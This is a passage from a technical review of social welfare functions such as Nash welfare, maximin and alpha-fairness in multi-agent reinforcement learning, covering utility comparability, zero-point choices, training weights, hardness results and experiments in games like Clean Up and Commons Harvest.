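**Levels and differences.** All agents share both a unit and a zero point, although the choice of either is still arbitrary. The permissible formulas are

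W = m + g(u₁ − m, …, u_N − m)

where m is mean utility and g is any function that doubles when all the deviations double, provided that W still rises with each agent's utility. One member of this class is (1 − γ) × mean + γ × minimum, with γ between 0 and 1. It gives P a score of 7 − 3γ and Q a score of 6.5 − 0.5γ, so Q wins when γ is above 0.2. The comparability assumption doesn't say what γ should be. Rank-weighted sums belong here too, since they use levels to rank the agents and differences to add up their utilities. That includes equality times productivity, which treats simulated coins as fully comparable.

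Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even these rules must be insensitive to a range of distributional issues. By definition, adding the same amount to everyone's utility can't change the ranking, so a designer can't, for example, give equality more priority when everyone is badly off than when everyone is comfortable.

Alpha-fairness allows that kind of priority, but most alpha-fair functions fit none of the four classes. At α = 2, Q scores higher than P, but adding 11 to both agents' utilities puts P ahead. A designer who picks α = 2 is therefore assuming not only full comparability but also that zero utility corresponds to a real condition, such as having no income.

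### Rewards that a designer typed in

In machine learning, the utilities are usually returns, calculated from rewards that a designer chose. For a single agent, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding a constant bonus per step if all episodes have the same length. Once a welfare function combines several agents' returns, either adjustment can change which policy is best.

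Suppose a designer gives one robot 2 points for each delivery and another robot 1 point for each room it cleans. Under the utilitarian sum, one delivery then counts as much as two clean rooms, whether or not the designer intended that. Fan and colleagues consider it a practical advantage of Nash welfare that designers don't have to tune the relative scales of the rewards. But the ranking under Nash welfare still depends on where each agent's zero point is set. If one agent receives a penalty of 0.01 per step, its return over an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps falls by 10, and shifts of that size changed the result for P and Q.

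Units can also act as weights when the numbers come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem as the reason for fitting a reward that adds up users' utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses a model of such pooled feedback and proves that a participant can generally gain by scaling up their reported preferences, with no limit beyond which further exaggeration stops helping. In practice, a participant would exaggerate by choosing as consistently as someone with much stronger feelings. The result concerns incentives in a model, so it doesn't show that annotators behave this way.

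### The constant that keeps Nash welfare positive

Programs that maximise Nash welfare usually maximise the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so programmers shift the utilities upward. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) add a constant ν to each agent's expected return "to ensure positiveness". Adding a constant moves the zero point, which can change which outcome ranks highest and how heavily training weights each agent.

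Adding ν to both agents' utilities makes P's product (10 + ν)(4 + ν) and Q's (6 + ν)(7 + ν). Q's product is larger if ν is below 2, and P's is larger if ν is above 2. As ν grows, a fixed gain becomes nearly the same proportion of every agent's total, so the ranking approaches that of the plain sum.

A fixed constant also undermines the main reason for using Nash welfare here, which is that the ranking doesn't depend on the units of each agent's utility. At ν = 3, P leads Q by 91 to 90. If the designer doubles agent 2's rewards and keeps ν at 3, Q leads by 153 to 143. A benchmark outcome avoids this problem because agent 2's utility for the benchmark doubles too.

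*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) defines its altruistic games by subtracting the lowest payoff that any player can get. If P and Q were the only outcomes, that payoff would be 4, and subtracting it would leave (6, 0) for P and (2, 3) for Q. P's product would then be 0 however well agent 1 did. This zero point puts any outcome that gives someone the lowest possible payoff at the bottom, which is a strong ethical position.

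The zero point also affects how altruistic agents need to be to cooperate. The same paper works out when two players will cooperate if each maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus w times the logarithm of the other's. Suppose a game gives each player 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1. By the paper's formula, cooperation is stable once w reaches about 0.16. Adding 10 to every payoff doesn't change selfish players' incentives, but it raises the required w to about 0.29.

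The designer must choose some zero point, and that choice determines which gains count as proportionally large. The worst case, the status quo and what each agent could get alone are all defensible choices, but each needs a justification based on the situation, and keeping the code from crashing isn't enough.

### Three rules for curtailing solar power

Hall and colleagues illustrate the framework with households that have solar panels on the same local grid. When the panels could produce more than the grid can carry, the operator has to curtail them, meaning that it orders some households to produce less. Household i loses θᵢ for every kilowatt of curtailment. The rule depends on what the operator can say about these losses:

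- If a kilowatt costs every household the same, as it might with identical rooftop systems on the same tariff, differences are comparable. The operator adds up the losses and minimises total curtailment.
- If the θᵢ differ and the operator can't verify them, the scales are separate. With full curtailment as the benchmark, Nash welfare maximises the product of the amounts that the households may produce, which engineers call proportional fairness.
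- If the operator can tell only which household is worse affected, levels alone are comparable. With equal θᵢ, maximin minimises the largest curtailment.

Suppose house A can produce 10 kilowatts and house B can produce 4. B is further out and strains the grid twice as much per kilowatt, so A's output plus twice B's output can't exceed 12.

| Rule | A produces | B produces | A's curtailment | B's curtailment | Total produced |
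| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian sum, equal θ | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Nash welfare | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Maximin, equal θ | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

If B in fact loses three times as much per kilowatt as A, minimising the total loss means letting each house produce 4 kilowatts. An operator who wrongly assumed equal losses would have cut B to 1. The Nash allocation stays at 6 and 3 for any values of θ, but it yields 2 kilowatts less clean power than the allocation in the top row.

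### Measuring a proxy for utility

A grid operator can't observe households' utility, and households may keep their preferences private or misreport them to get a better deal. The operator therefore relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for utility. Hall and colleagues ask when ranking outcomes by the proxy gives the same result as ranking them by the true utilities.

The utilitarian sum generally requires the proxy to convert into true utility at the same rate for every agent, though each agent may have its own zero. Maximin requires only that the same increasing function convert utility into the proxy for every agent. Nash welfare works even if the conversion rates are unknown and differ between agents, provided that the proxy measures gains from the right benchmark.

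In one simulation, a video server divides its transmitting power among three viewers, with frame rate as the proxy for utility. Under the utilitarian sum, it gives all the power to the viewers who can use it most efficiently. That makes sense only if an extra frame per second is worth the same to everyone. Nash welfare leads to equal power, while maximin pushes towards equal frame rates, however much power a viewer with a poor connection needs.

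In the solar example, the loss θᵢ per kilowatt is also a proxy, and not a very accurate one. A household's first kilowatts replace expensive power from the grid, the next ones run appliances that matter less, and the household exports what is left. Losing a kilowatt therefore does more harm when the household is producing little. Hall and colleagues solve this by moving the Nash benchmark from full curtailment to the point where a household exports nothing. Exported power then gives the same ranking as the true gains, as long as every household exports something.

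The new benchmark makes the measurement reliable, but it can change who gets what. Suppose house A uses 4 kilowatts itself and house B uses 1, with the same limit on production as before. Maximising the product of their exports lets A produce 7 kilowatts and B 2.5, compared with 6 and 3 under the original benchmark. The change favours the house that consumes more, and that needs a justification other than ease of measurement.

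### Is comparability a fact?

An opponent can object that comparability is an ethical stipulation, not a fact that the designer discovers and must follow, as the discussion so far has suggested. On this view, a designer who derives the formula from comparability still makes an ethical choice, only at an earlier step. Hall and colleagues partly concede this when they describe the comparability class as "both a normative stance" and an information filter. Shilov and colleagues write that politics, social agreements and public sentiment can guide the decision.

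Their traffic example supports the opponent. A designer can treat delays as comparable between commuters because everyone has 24 hours in a day, or refuse to compare them because long-distance commuters may have accepted the journey in return for a larger house. More accurate traffic measurements won't show which view is right. Shilov and colleagues add that designers can run the procedure in reverse, starting from the kind of fairness they want and working out how much comparability it requires. A grid operator who already favours equal curtailment could simply declare that only levels are comparable.

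Losses may be comparable even if the operator doesn't know how they compare. If the θᵢ in the solar example are real but unknown, a utilitarian can minimise the expected loss. When the operator has no reason to think that either house loses more per kilowatt, this again means minimising total curtailment rather than maximising Nash welfare. The argument for Nash welfare therefore also needs a fairness claim, that the choice shouldn't depend on a guess about whose losses are greater. This claim is reasonable when a wrong guess could leave someone with almost nothing.

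Better information about utilities doesn't determine which formula to use either, because it permits more of them. If both levels and differences of utility can be compared between people, the sum, maximin and every mixture of the two are admissible. Knowing what can be compared can therefore show that a formula is unjustified, but choosing among the admissible ones requires further ethical premises.

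Requiring a common unit is still useful because it rules out some sums. Seconds and coins each provide a common unit, even if people disagree about whether a second or a coin matters equally to everyone. Rewards that a designer set separately for each agent have no common unit unless someone argues for one, and without that argument there is no reason to treat their sum as a measure of the agents' total welfare.

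## How the formula enters training

Even when the utilities have a defensible meaning, the designer has to decide whether to apply the formula to each step's rewards, each episode's returns, or expected returns, which are averages over all the episodes a policy might produce. The utilitarian sum ranks policies the same way in all three cases, but most other formulas don't.

### Steps, episodes and averages

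Suppose two agents take turns using a machine in a two-step episode. Agent 1 gets a reward of 10 at the first step, and agent 2 gets 10 at the second. If the designer multiplies the agents' rewards at each step and adds the products, the score is 0, because one of the two rewards is 0 at each step. If the designer instead multiplies the agents' returns, meaning their total rewards for the episode, the score is 10 × 10 = 100.

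A policy that gives both agents 1 at every step scores 2 by the step-by-step method and 4 over the episode. The step-by-step method ranks this policy above taking turns, even though taking turns gives each agent five times as much. The method is appealing because it produces an ordinary reward that any standard algorithm can maximise. It is reasonable when a later gain can't make up for an earlier loss, as with daily meals, but in other cases it penalises agents for taking turns.

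Chance creates a similar problem across episodes. Suppose policy X gives the two agents either (10, 0) or (0, 10), depending on a coin flip, while policy Y always gives them (4, 4).

| Objective | X | Y | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash welfare of expected returns | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 4 = 16 | X |
| Expected Nash welfare | average of 0 and 0 = 0 | 16 | Y |
| Utilitarian sum, either way | 10 | 8 | X |

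"Welfare of expected returns" means averaging each agent's returns before applying the formula. "Expected welfare" means applying the formula to each episode and then averaging the scores. Hall and colleagues use the economists' terms for the two kinds of fairness, ex ante for fairness in expected outcomes and ex post for fairness in actual outcomes.

Researchers disagree about whether to maximise expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare, because they don't want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair in every episode and fair only on average. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the formula is non-linear, and that the designer must use the welfare of expected returns. But non-linearity only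 explains why the two objectives differ, not which of them is fair.

### What each objective gives up

Economists had a version of this dispute in the 1950s and 1960s. Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum requires society to choose between risky prospects as a rational individual would, by maximising an expected value. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example. Suppose society has one indivisible good and can either give it to Ann or flip a coin between Ann and Bob. If the two outcomes are equally good for society, Harsanyi's requirement implies that the coin flip is no better than giving the good to Ann. Diamond thought the coin flip was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

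If having the good is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0, Nash welfare of expected returns ranks the coin flip above giving the good to Ann, as Diamond does. The coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and giving the good to Ann scores 1 × 0 = 0. Expected Nash welfare is 0 in both cases because one person always ends up without the good.

Each objective has a drawback. In the earlier example, both agents expect 5 from X and 4 from Y, so if they care only about their expected returns, they both prefer X. A designer who maximises expected Nash welfare chooses Y anyway. Maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns selects X, but once the coin has landed, one agent is going to get nothing. A planner who could still switch to Y would then raise Nash welfare from 0 to 16, abandoning the policy it had ranked first even though nothing unexpected had happened. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a designer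 who accepts neither drawback must use a weighted sum.

The choice matters less when the same agents return many times. Over 1,000 independent episodes, each agent would get about 5,000 under X and 4,000 under Y. If the designer treated all 1,000 as one episode, X would rank first under both objectives. But if each episode is a different pair of patients competing for one treatment, a high average doesn't help the patient who goes untreated. Deciding where an episode begins and ends is therefore partly a judgement about fairness.

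A designer who maximizes expected welfare must also choose between the product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms of the agents' utilities, which rank certain outcomes the same way but can rank gambles differently. For example, a coin flip might give both agents 1 or both agents 9, while the alternative gives both 5 for certain. The expected product is higher for the coin flip (41 against 25), the expected geometric mean is 5 for both options, and the expected sum of logarithms is higher for the certain 5.

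| Version of Nash welfare | Expected score of the gamble | Score of the certain outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 41 | 25 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.20 | 3.22 |

The agents always fare equally well here, so inequality doesn't affect the result. The three versions differ only in how they treat risk. A designer who switches from the product to logarithms for numerical convenience also makes the objective more risk-averse.

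### Policies that remember

Fan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members have different tastes. To treat them fairly, the assistant needs to know who got their favourite last week. Most reinforcement learning algorithms look for a stationary policy, which chooses an action from the current state alone, and the current state may not include that information.

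A simple example shows how much Nash welfare can be lost when a policy ignores past rewards. One of n users, picked at random, receives 1 unit. The learning system then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 unit to everyone else. If its policy uses the reward history, it can leave out the user who already has 1 unit, so everyone ends up with exactly 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A stationary policy doesn't use that history, so it has only a 1/n chance of leaving out the right user. If it leaves out anyone else, that user ends up with 0 and Nash welfare is 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, or 0.1 with ten users.

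Maximising the welfare of expected returns doesn't require this memory. In the same example, a policy that leaves out a user at random gives every user an expected return of 1, which is as good as remembering. This holds in general because expected returns depend only on how often a policy takes each action in each state at each step. A policy that randomises with the right probabilities can reproduce any achievable set of these frequencies using only the state and the step number.

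A designer who wants to maximise expected welfare can supply the missing memory by adding each agent's running total to the state. Siddique and colleagues do this and set the reward at each step to the increase in welfare:

reward = W(R + r) − W(R)

where R is the list of running totals and r is the list of new rewards. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the welfare of the final totals minus the welfare of the starting totals. An ordinary algorithm can then maximise the sum of these rewards.

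Suppose welfare is a rank-weighted sum with a weight of 2 on the worse-off agent and 1 on the other, and the running totals are (10, 2). Welfare is 2 × 2 + 10 = 14. Giving agent 1 another unit raises it to 15, and giving agent 2 another unit raises it to 16, so the rewards are 1 and 2. If the totals were (2, 10), the rewards would be 2 and 1. Because the rewards depend on the running totals, the state has to include them, which makes the learning problem much larger. If each of two agents can have any whole-number total from 0 to 100, every original state becomes 10,201 states.

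Siddique and colleagues state that maximising these rewards is equivalent to maximising the welfare of expected returns, but their derivation gives expected welfare, which is the average of the final welfare scores. With weights of 2 and 1, the welfare of expected returns is 15 for X and 12 for Y, while expected welfare is 10 for X and 12 for Y. Their stated objective would therefore favour X, while their training reward would favour Y. They train their agents on expected welfare but evaluate them on the welfare of expected returns, averaging the returns before applying the formula.

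Fan and colleagues use a different method, Welfare Q-Learning. For each action in each state, it stores a list of estimated future returns, one per user. It then picks the action that maximises

W(rewards so far + estimated future returns)

This method accounts for the past but still averages over future random outcomes. In the coin-flip example, it estimates (5, 5) for X and (4, 4) for Y, so it picks X, whose expected Nash welfare is 0. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that the method finds the best policy.

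One step in the proof that the estimates converge looks doubtful. The proof requires each update to shrink the largest difference between any two tables of estimates. Suppose one table gives two actions the values (5.1, 4) and (4, 5), and another gives them (5, 4) and (4, 5.1). The tables differ by at most 0.1, but under Nash welfare the best action is worth (5.1, 4) in the first table and (4, 5.1) in the second. The update passes these values back to earlier states, where the difference becomes 1.1 before discounting. The method may still converge in practice, as it appeared to do in the experiments.

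### Adding the formula to a finished policy

Siddique and colleagues designed their method for a policy that somebody has already trained to maximise total reward. They leave that policy unchanged and train a separate network, a welfare critic, to estimate how much each action will add to welfare. When the system runs, it adjusts the original probability of each action:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(estimated welfare gain / β)

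A smaller β gives welfare more influence. Suppose the original policy takes two actions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their estimated welfare gains are 1 and 2. With β = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.46 and 0.54.

A company could use this method to serve clients with different ideas of fairness without retraining its main system for each one. However, the mathematics justifies only one step of improvement from the original policy, which may not be enough. In a simulated farm with four crops, the adjustment raised the total reward of one standard algorithm from 700 to 804, but the lowest crop return rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. When Siddique and colleagues trained the same algorithm on a rank-weighted sum from the start, the total was 483 and the lowest crop return was 52. But in their simulation of two endangered species, the adjusted policies protected the smaller population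 better than policies trained for fairness from the start.

### The slope of the formula as a training weight

When the formula is part of training from the start, it changes how much each agent's gains and losses count in every update. To see how, write Vᵢ for agent i's expected return and suppose that the designer wants to maximise W(V₁, …, V_N). A small change in the policy changes each Vᵢ by a small amount ΔVᵢ, and welfare changes by approximately

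ΔW ≈ Σ (∂W/∂Vᵢ) × ΔVᵢ

The term ∂W/∂Vᵢ is the slope of the welfare function for agent i, meaning how fast welfare rises as that agent's return rises.

Reinforcement learning already has a way to estimate the effect on each return. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is agent i's expected return after action a in state s, and Vᵢ(s) is its expected return from that state under the current policy. Making an action slightly more likely changes agent i's expected return in proportion to Aᵢ. Combining this with the formula for ΔW gives the training signal for the action:

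signal = Σ (∂W/∂Vᵢ) × Aᵢ(s, a)

If the signal is positive, training makes the action more likely. Under the utilitarian sum, every slope is 1, so the signal is the unweighted sum of the advantages. Under alpha-fairness with an offset ν, the slope is 1/(ν + Vᵢ)^α.

Suppose two agents have expected returns of 100 and 10, and an action has an advantage of +6 for the richer agent and −1 for the poorer one.

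| α | Offset | Richer agent's weight | Poorer agent's weight | Poorer agent's weight relative to richer | Signal for the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | −0.0094 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0091 | 0.05 | 5.5 | +0.0045 |

At α = 1, training discourages the action when there is no offset and encourages it when the offset is 10, so the offset can reverse what the agents learn.

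These weights also change during training, unlike the delivery company's fixed weights. With α = 1 and no offset, the poorer agent's relative weight falls from 10 to 2 when its return rises from 10 to 50 and the richer agent's stays at 100.

The derivation applies to the welfare of expected returns. Under expected welfare, the slope varies between episodes because the value of another unit of reward depends on what each agent has already received in that episode, so methods for expected welfare have to keep a running total of each agent's reward.

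### Alpha-fair heterogeneous-agent learning

Xu and colleagues build a full algorithm on these weights. They start from an existing method, heterogeneous-agent trust region learning, in which every agent has its own policy and all of them maximise one shared reward. "Trust region" means that each update keeps the new policy close to the old one, because estimates based on the old policy become unreliable as behaviour changes. Xu and colleagues replace the shared advantage with what they call the fair advantage:

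A_F(s, a) = Σ Aᵢ(s, a) / (ν + Vᵢ(s₀))^α

where s₀ is the state in which the episode began. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The agents run their current policies and record what happens.
2. A separate critic for each agent estimates that agent's expected return and advantages.
3. The algorithm combines the advantages into the fair advantage, which all the agents share.
4. It puts the agents in a random order.
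5. The first agent in the order changes its policy to increase the fair advantage, subject to a penalty for moving too far. Each later agent does the same, taking into account the changes that earlier agents have just made.
6. The critics update their estimates, and the next round begins.

The robots in the corridor show why the agents update in sequence. Suppose one robot plans to keep left and the other to keep right, so they are about to collide. Either could prevent this by switching sides, but if both switch at once, they still collide. When they update in sequence, one switches, and the other takes that into account and keeps its original plan.

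Xu and colleagues use an objective that combines the two treatments of chance. They average each agent's returns from a given starting state, apply alpha-fairness to those averages, and then average the scores over starting states. Whether policy X ranks above policy Y therefore depends on when the coin flip happens, even though each agent's chances are the same either way. With α = 1 and their offset of 0.1, Y scores 2.82, while X scores 3.26 if the coin flip happens during the episode and 0.01 if it determines the starting state.

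### What the improvement theorem covers

In their main theorem, Xu and colleagues prove that the fair objective never falls from one round to the next, that its value converges, and that any joint policy the process settles on is a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise the shared objective by changing only its own policy. The concept is unrelated to Nash welfare, apart from the name.

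An equilibrium of this kind can be far from the best outcome. Suppose each robot gets 5 if both keep right, 2 if both keep left and 1 if they collide. Nash welfare is 25 when both keep right and 4 when both keep left. Both keeping left is still an equilibrium, because either robot would cause a collision by switching alone, so training can stop there without contradicting the theorem.

An agent's return can fall even while the objective steadily improves. At α = 1 without an offset, moving from returns of (100, 10) to (80, 13) counts as progress because the product of the returns rises from 1,000 to 1,040, but the richer agent loses 20.

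The theorem also depends on strong assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agents can observe the full state.
- Rewards are positive and bounded, which rules out many environments with penalties.
- Every policy gives every action at least a small probability.
- The algorithm knows the advantages exactly and finds the best penalised update each time.
- Every order of agents has some chance of coming up.

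The penalty that guarantees improvement is also very large. For two agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages no larger than 1, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a penalty coefficient of 79,200 at α = 0 and about 8.8 million at α = 1 with an offset of 0.1. Updates made under such a penalty would be tiny. The two practical versions of the algorithm drop it and instead limit how far each policy can move, with either a fixed bound or a clipped objective. They also use neural networks that estimate advantages from samples, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

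Xu and colleagues found that performance deteriorated when α was above 1, which they attribute to training's heavy dependence on the weakest learners. With an offset of 0.1 and α = 1.5, for example, an agent with a return of 0 counts about 1,000 times as much as an agent with a return of 10. If a weak agent fails to explore or gets stuck, its erratic signal dominates everyone's training. They report that smaller updates only partly solve the problem, although their fair agents did well in several of the experiments.

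### Why maximin is hard to train on

Under maximin, the worst-off agent's weight is 1 and every other agent's is 0. With returns of 10, 11 and 50, training uses only the first agent's advantages and discards the others'. Suppose an update raises the first agent's return from 10 to 12 but cuts the second's from 11 to 9. The minimum has fallen from 10 to 9, and the next update will use only the second agent's advantages. Training can alternate between agents like this for a long time. It can also favour the wrong agent, because noisy estimates may misidentify who is worst-off.

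Maximin is also non-smooth, meaning its slope changes abruptly. If two agents both have 10, giving one of them another unit leaves the minimum at 10, but taking a unit away lowers it to 9, so an algorithm has no single slope to follow at that point.

Rank-weighted sums reduce the problem. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from poorest to richest, every agent contributes to the signal. If the two poorest agents swap places, their weights change from 3 and 2 to 2 and 3, whereas under maximin the agent that had been poorest would lose all its influence. The slope still jumps when agents swap ranks. Choosing weights that are closer together shrinks the jump but gives less priority to the worst-off.

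If the reward is equality times productivity, the richest agent has a weight of 0, so its advantages don't contribute to the training signal. Training a planner on this reward is also difficult because the workers it taxes are learning at the same time.

Alpha-fairness with a high but finite α is a smooth substitute for maximin. At α = 10, an agent with a return of 10 gets 2.6 times the weight of one with 11, so the weights change gradually when the two returns are close. But the same agent gets nearly 10 million times the weight of one with 50, so training still ignores the better-off agent almost completely.

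### Known guarantees and hardness results

How hard it is to find the best policy depends heavily on whether the designer maximises expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, even when the environment involves no chance and is small enough to list every state. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in every such problem.

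The proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible items among several users, who each value them differently, into a reinforcement learning problem. At each step, the system sees one item and chooses who gets it. A policy that came close to maximising Nash welfare would also come close to solving the division problem, which is known to be APX-hard.

The same problem becomes easy under the welfare of expected returns, because a lottery can substitute for dividing an item. Giving somebody an item with probability one half adds half its value to that person's expected return. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) notes that when the designer has a complete model of the environment, linear programming can find the best policy for maximin, rank-weighted sums and Nash welfare, all applied to expected returns. For maximin, the program maximises a new variable z, subject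 to every agent's expected return being at least z, which also avoids the non-smooth slope.

They also study the case where the system has to learn how the environment behaves. Their algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, plans as if the most favourable one were true, and updates the set after each episode. They measure its regret, the total amount by which its welfare scores fall short of the best policy's over all T episodes. For n agents, S states, A actions and H steps per episode, with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

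| Objective, applied to expected returns | Regret is at most | Regret can be at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Rank-weighted sum | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash welfare (product) | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) | n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT) |

All the upper bounds grow with the square root of T, the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes halves the bound on the average shortfall per episode. For Nash welfare, however, both bounds grow exponentially with the number of agents.

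Much of the exponential growth in the bounds for Nash welfare comes from the units, which weakens the objection to using it. With five agents and ten steps, the product of returns can be as high as 100,000, while the minimum can't exceed 10. If we divide each upper bound by the largest possible score, we get nHS√(AT) for Nash welfare and HS√(AT) for maximin, which differ only by a factor of n. The same division removes the exponential growth from the lower bound. However, if even the best policy has a product far below the maximum, a small shortfall on this scale could be most of the welfare available.

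Mandal and Gan also prove that if maximin can give each of n agents a positive expected return, the policy that maximises Nash welfare gives each agent at least 1/n of what that agent would get under the maximin policy. This guaranteed fraction is half for two agents but only a tenth for ten. They show that no higher fraction would hold in every case.

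## What cooperating agents learn under each objective

A guarantee about the best policy is little help in predicting what a group of agents will learn in practice. Researchers usually study this learning in sequential social dilemmas. The main experiments on fairness use three of these games, which differ in what agents give up to cooperate and in who benefits.

### Three games

In Clean Up, agents move around a grid with an orchard and a river, and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Waste gradually fills the river and stops the apples from growing. Any agent can clean the river, which helps everyone who eats apples, but cleaning earns no points and takes time away from the orchard.

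In Commons Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. An apple regrows only if others are nearby, and it regrows faster when there are more, so an agent that strips a patch destroys it for everyone. An agent that holds back risks losing the apples to another agent. Agents can also fire a beam at each other. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), the shooter loses 1 point and the agent it hits loses 50.

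Escape Room is the harshest of the three. At each step, five agents choose between pulling a lever, standing at a door and staying put. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point. If at least three agents pull at the same step, the door opens and each agent standing at it gets 10 points. The best possible total is 17, when three agents pull and the other two stand at the door (2 × 10 − 3). The agents at the lever get nothing from the escape they make possible, whereas a cleaner in Clean Up can eat apples later.

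Agents trained to maximize only their own rewards do badly. When Mohamed and colleagues trained such agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the agents never learned to pull the lever and rarely cleaned the river.

### Inequity aversion and early work on fairness

An influential early remedy was to make agents dislike inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had devised to describe people. Each agent keeps its own reward but loses utility when others are ahead of it or behind it:

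uᵢ = rᵢ − (a/(N − 1)) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (b/(N − 1)) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here e is again a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count less, a is the weight on being behind, and b is the weight on being ahead. Agents averse to being ahead share the cleaning in Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, aversion to being behind gives agents a reason to punish greedy harvesters.

Inequity aversion isn't a social welfare function, because each agent has its own ranking of outcomes, but it is closely related to one. For a single division of payoffs, the agents' utilities add up to the total payoff minus (a + b)/(N − 1) times the sum of the payoff gaps between each pair of agents. When a + b = 1, this equals equality times productivity.

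But each agent maximises its own utility, not this sum, and it can close a gap by harming whoever is ahead. For example, if an agent in a seven-agent Commons Harvest is 60 points behind another and hits it with the beam, the agent that fires loses 1 point and the gap narrows by 49. Counting only this pair, firing immediately raises that agent's utility if a × 49/6 is more than 1, which is true for any a above about 0.12.

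Hughes and colleagues held that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed incentives. They therefore reported several measures, including total return, an equality score based on the Gini index, and the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is late if they conserve the apples. Also in 2018, *SA-IGA* compared learning algorithms in two-player games by both the sum and the product of the players' payoffs. Both papers used welfare functions to evaluate agents trained on other objectives.

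Other researchers then built fairness into training. In their review of this work, Xu and colleagues say that methods that cap a measure such as the Gini index are easy to interpret but often specific to one application. They also describe methods that maximise a welfare function such as a rank-weighted sum or alpha-fairness. They object to inequity aversion because its rewards depend on history, so the same action in the same state can earn different rewards.

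### Training on alpha-fairness

Xu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of shared welfare functions. They trained agents in 500-step episodes of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, using the alpha-fair algorithm at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They also trained agents with the same underlying algorithm on the plain sum of rewards. They tested both practical versions of the algorithm, fixed-bound and clipped, and measured the number of apples eaten and the Gini index.

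In Commons Harvest, the alpha-fair agents ate slightly more apples than the agents trained on the sum, and their Gini index was lower. In Clean Up, they ate only marginally more apples but again divided them more equally, so fairness didn't reduce output in either environment. A higher α generally meant a lower Gini index.

If two groups use equally good training methods, the one trained to maximise the sum should end up with the higher sum. When it doesn't, it has failed to find the best policy for its objective. The experiment therefore suggests that alpha-fairness can help agents learn, perhaps because it keeps weak learners from falling behind. It doesn't show that the fairest policy is also the most productive.

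The trend did not hold at α = 1.5. In Commons Harvest, the clipped version no longer produced the most equal division, and in Clean Up its apple count dropped sharply during training. The fixed-bound version avoided this drop, but Xu and colleagues had limited its policy changes to a tenth of the size they allowed at the other values of α.

They also compared the new algorithm with the method Xu and colleagues introduced in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. At its highest altruism level, that method trains every agent on the sum of the logarithms of all the agents' expected returns. It has no guarantee of steady improvement, but it matched the new algorithm's fixed-bound version in Commons Harvest and seemed to do better than both versions in Clean Up, so the theorem behind the new algorithm brought no clear practical benefit here.

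In Clean Up, cleaning settled at about 200 actions per episode, and in Commons Harvest the apples lasted until the final step. The agents in every group shared a single reward, even in the groups trained on the sum, and this removed the conflict of interest that makes these games dilemmas. The choice of welfare function therefore seems to have mainly affected how the agents divided the work and the apples.

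The evidence is thin, however. Xu and colleagues present their results as learning curves and often say only that one method "seems" better. The shading around each curve shows the range within a moving window, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Some learning rates and clipping limits also differ between values of α.

### Who cleans and who eats

Mohamed and colleagues provide much more detail about who gains and who loses, but they vary something else. Their agents have no shared reward. Each agent maximises its own reward plus a social term, which takes one of three forms:

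- A benevolent agent gains when the other agents' average outcome rises.
- An agent with a social value orientation weighs its own outcome against the others' in a fixed ratio.
- An inequity-averse agent uses the formula of Hughes and colleagues.

Some agents could observe the others' rewards, while the rest estimated them by learning a model of their own rewards and applying it to what they saw others do. For example, an agent that had learned that apples are worth 1 point would credit another agent with 1 point for eating one. The researchers chose the weights in three trial runs and then trained each type of group eight more times from scratch. The table shows the results for five agents in Clean Up.

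| Agents' preference | Others' rewards | Apples eaten | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's apples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not used | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolent | Observed | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolent | Estimated | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
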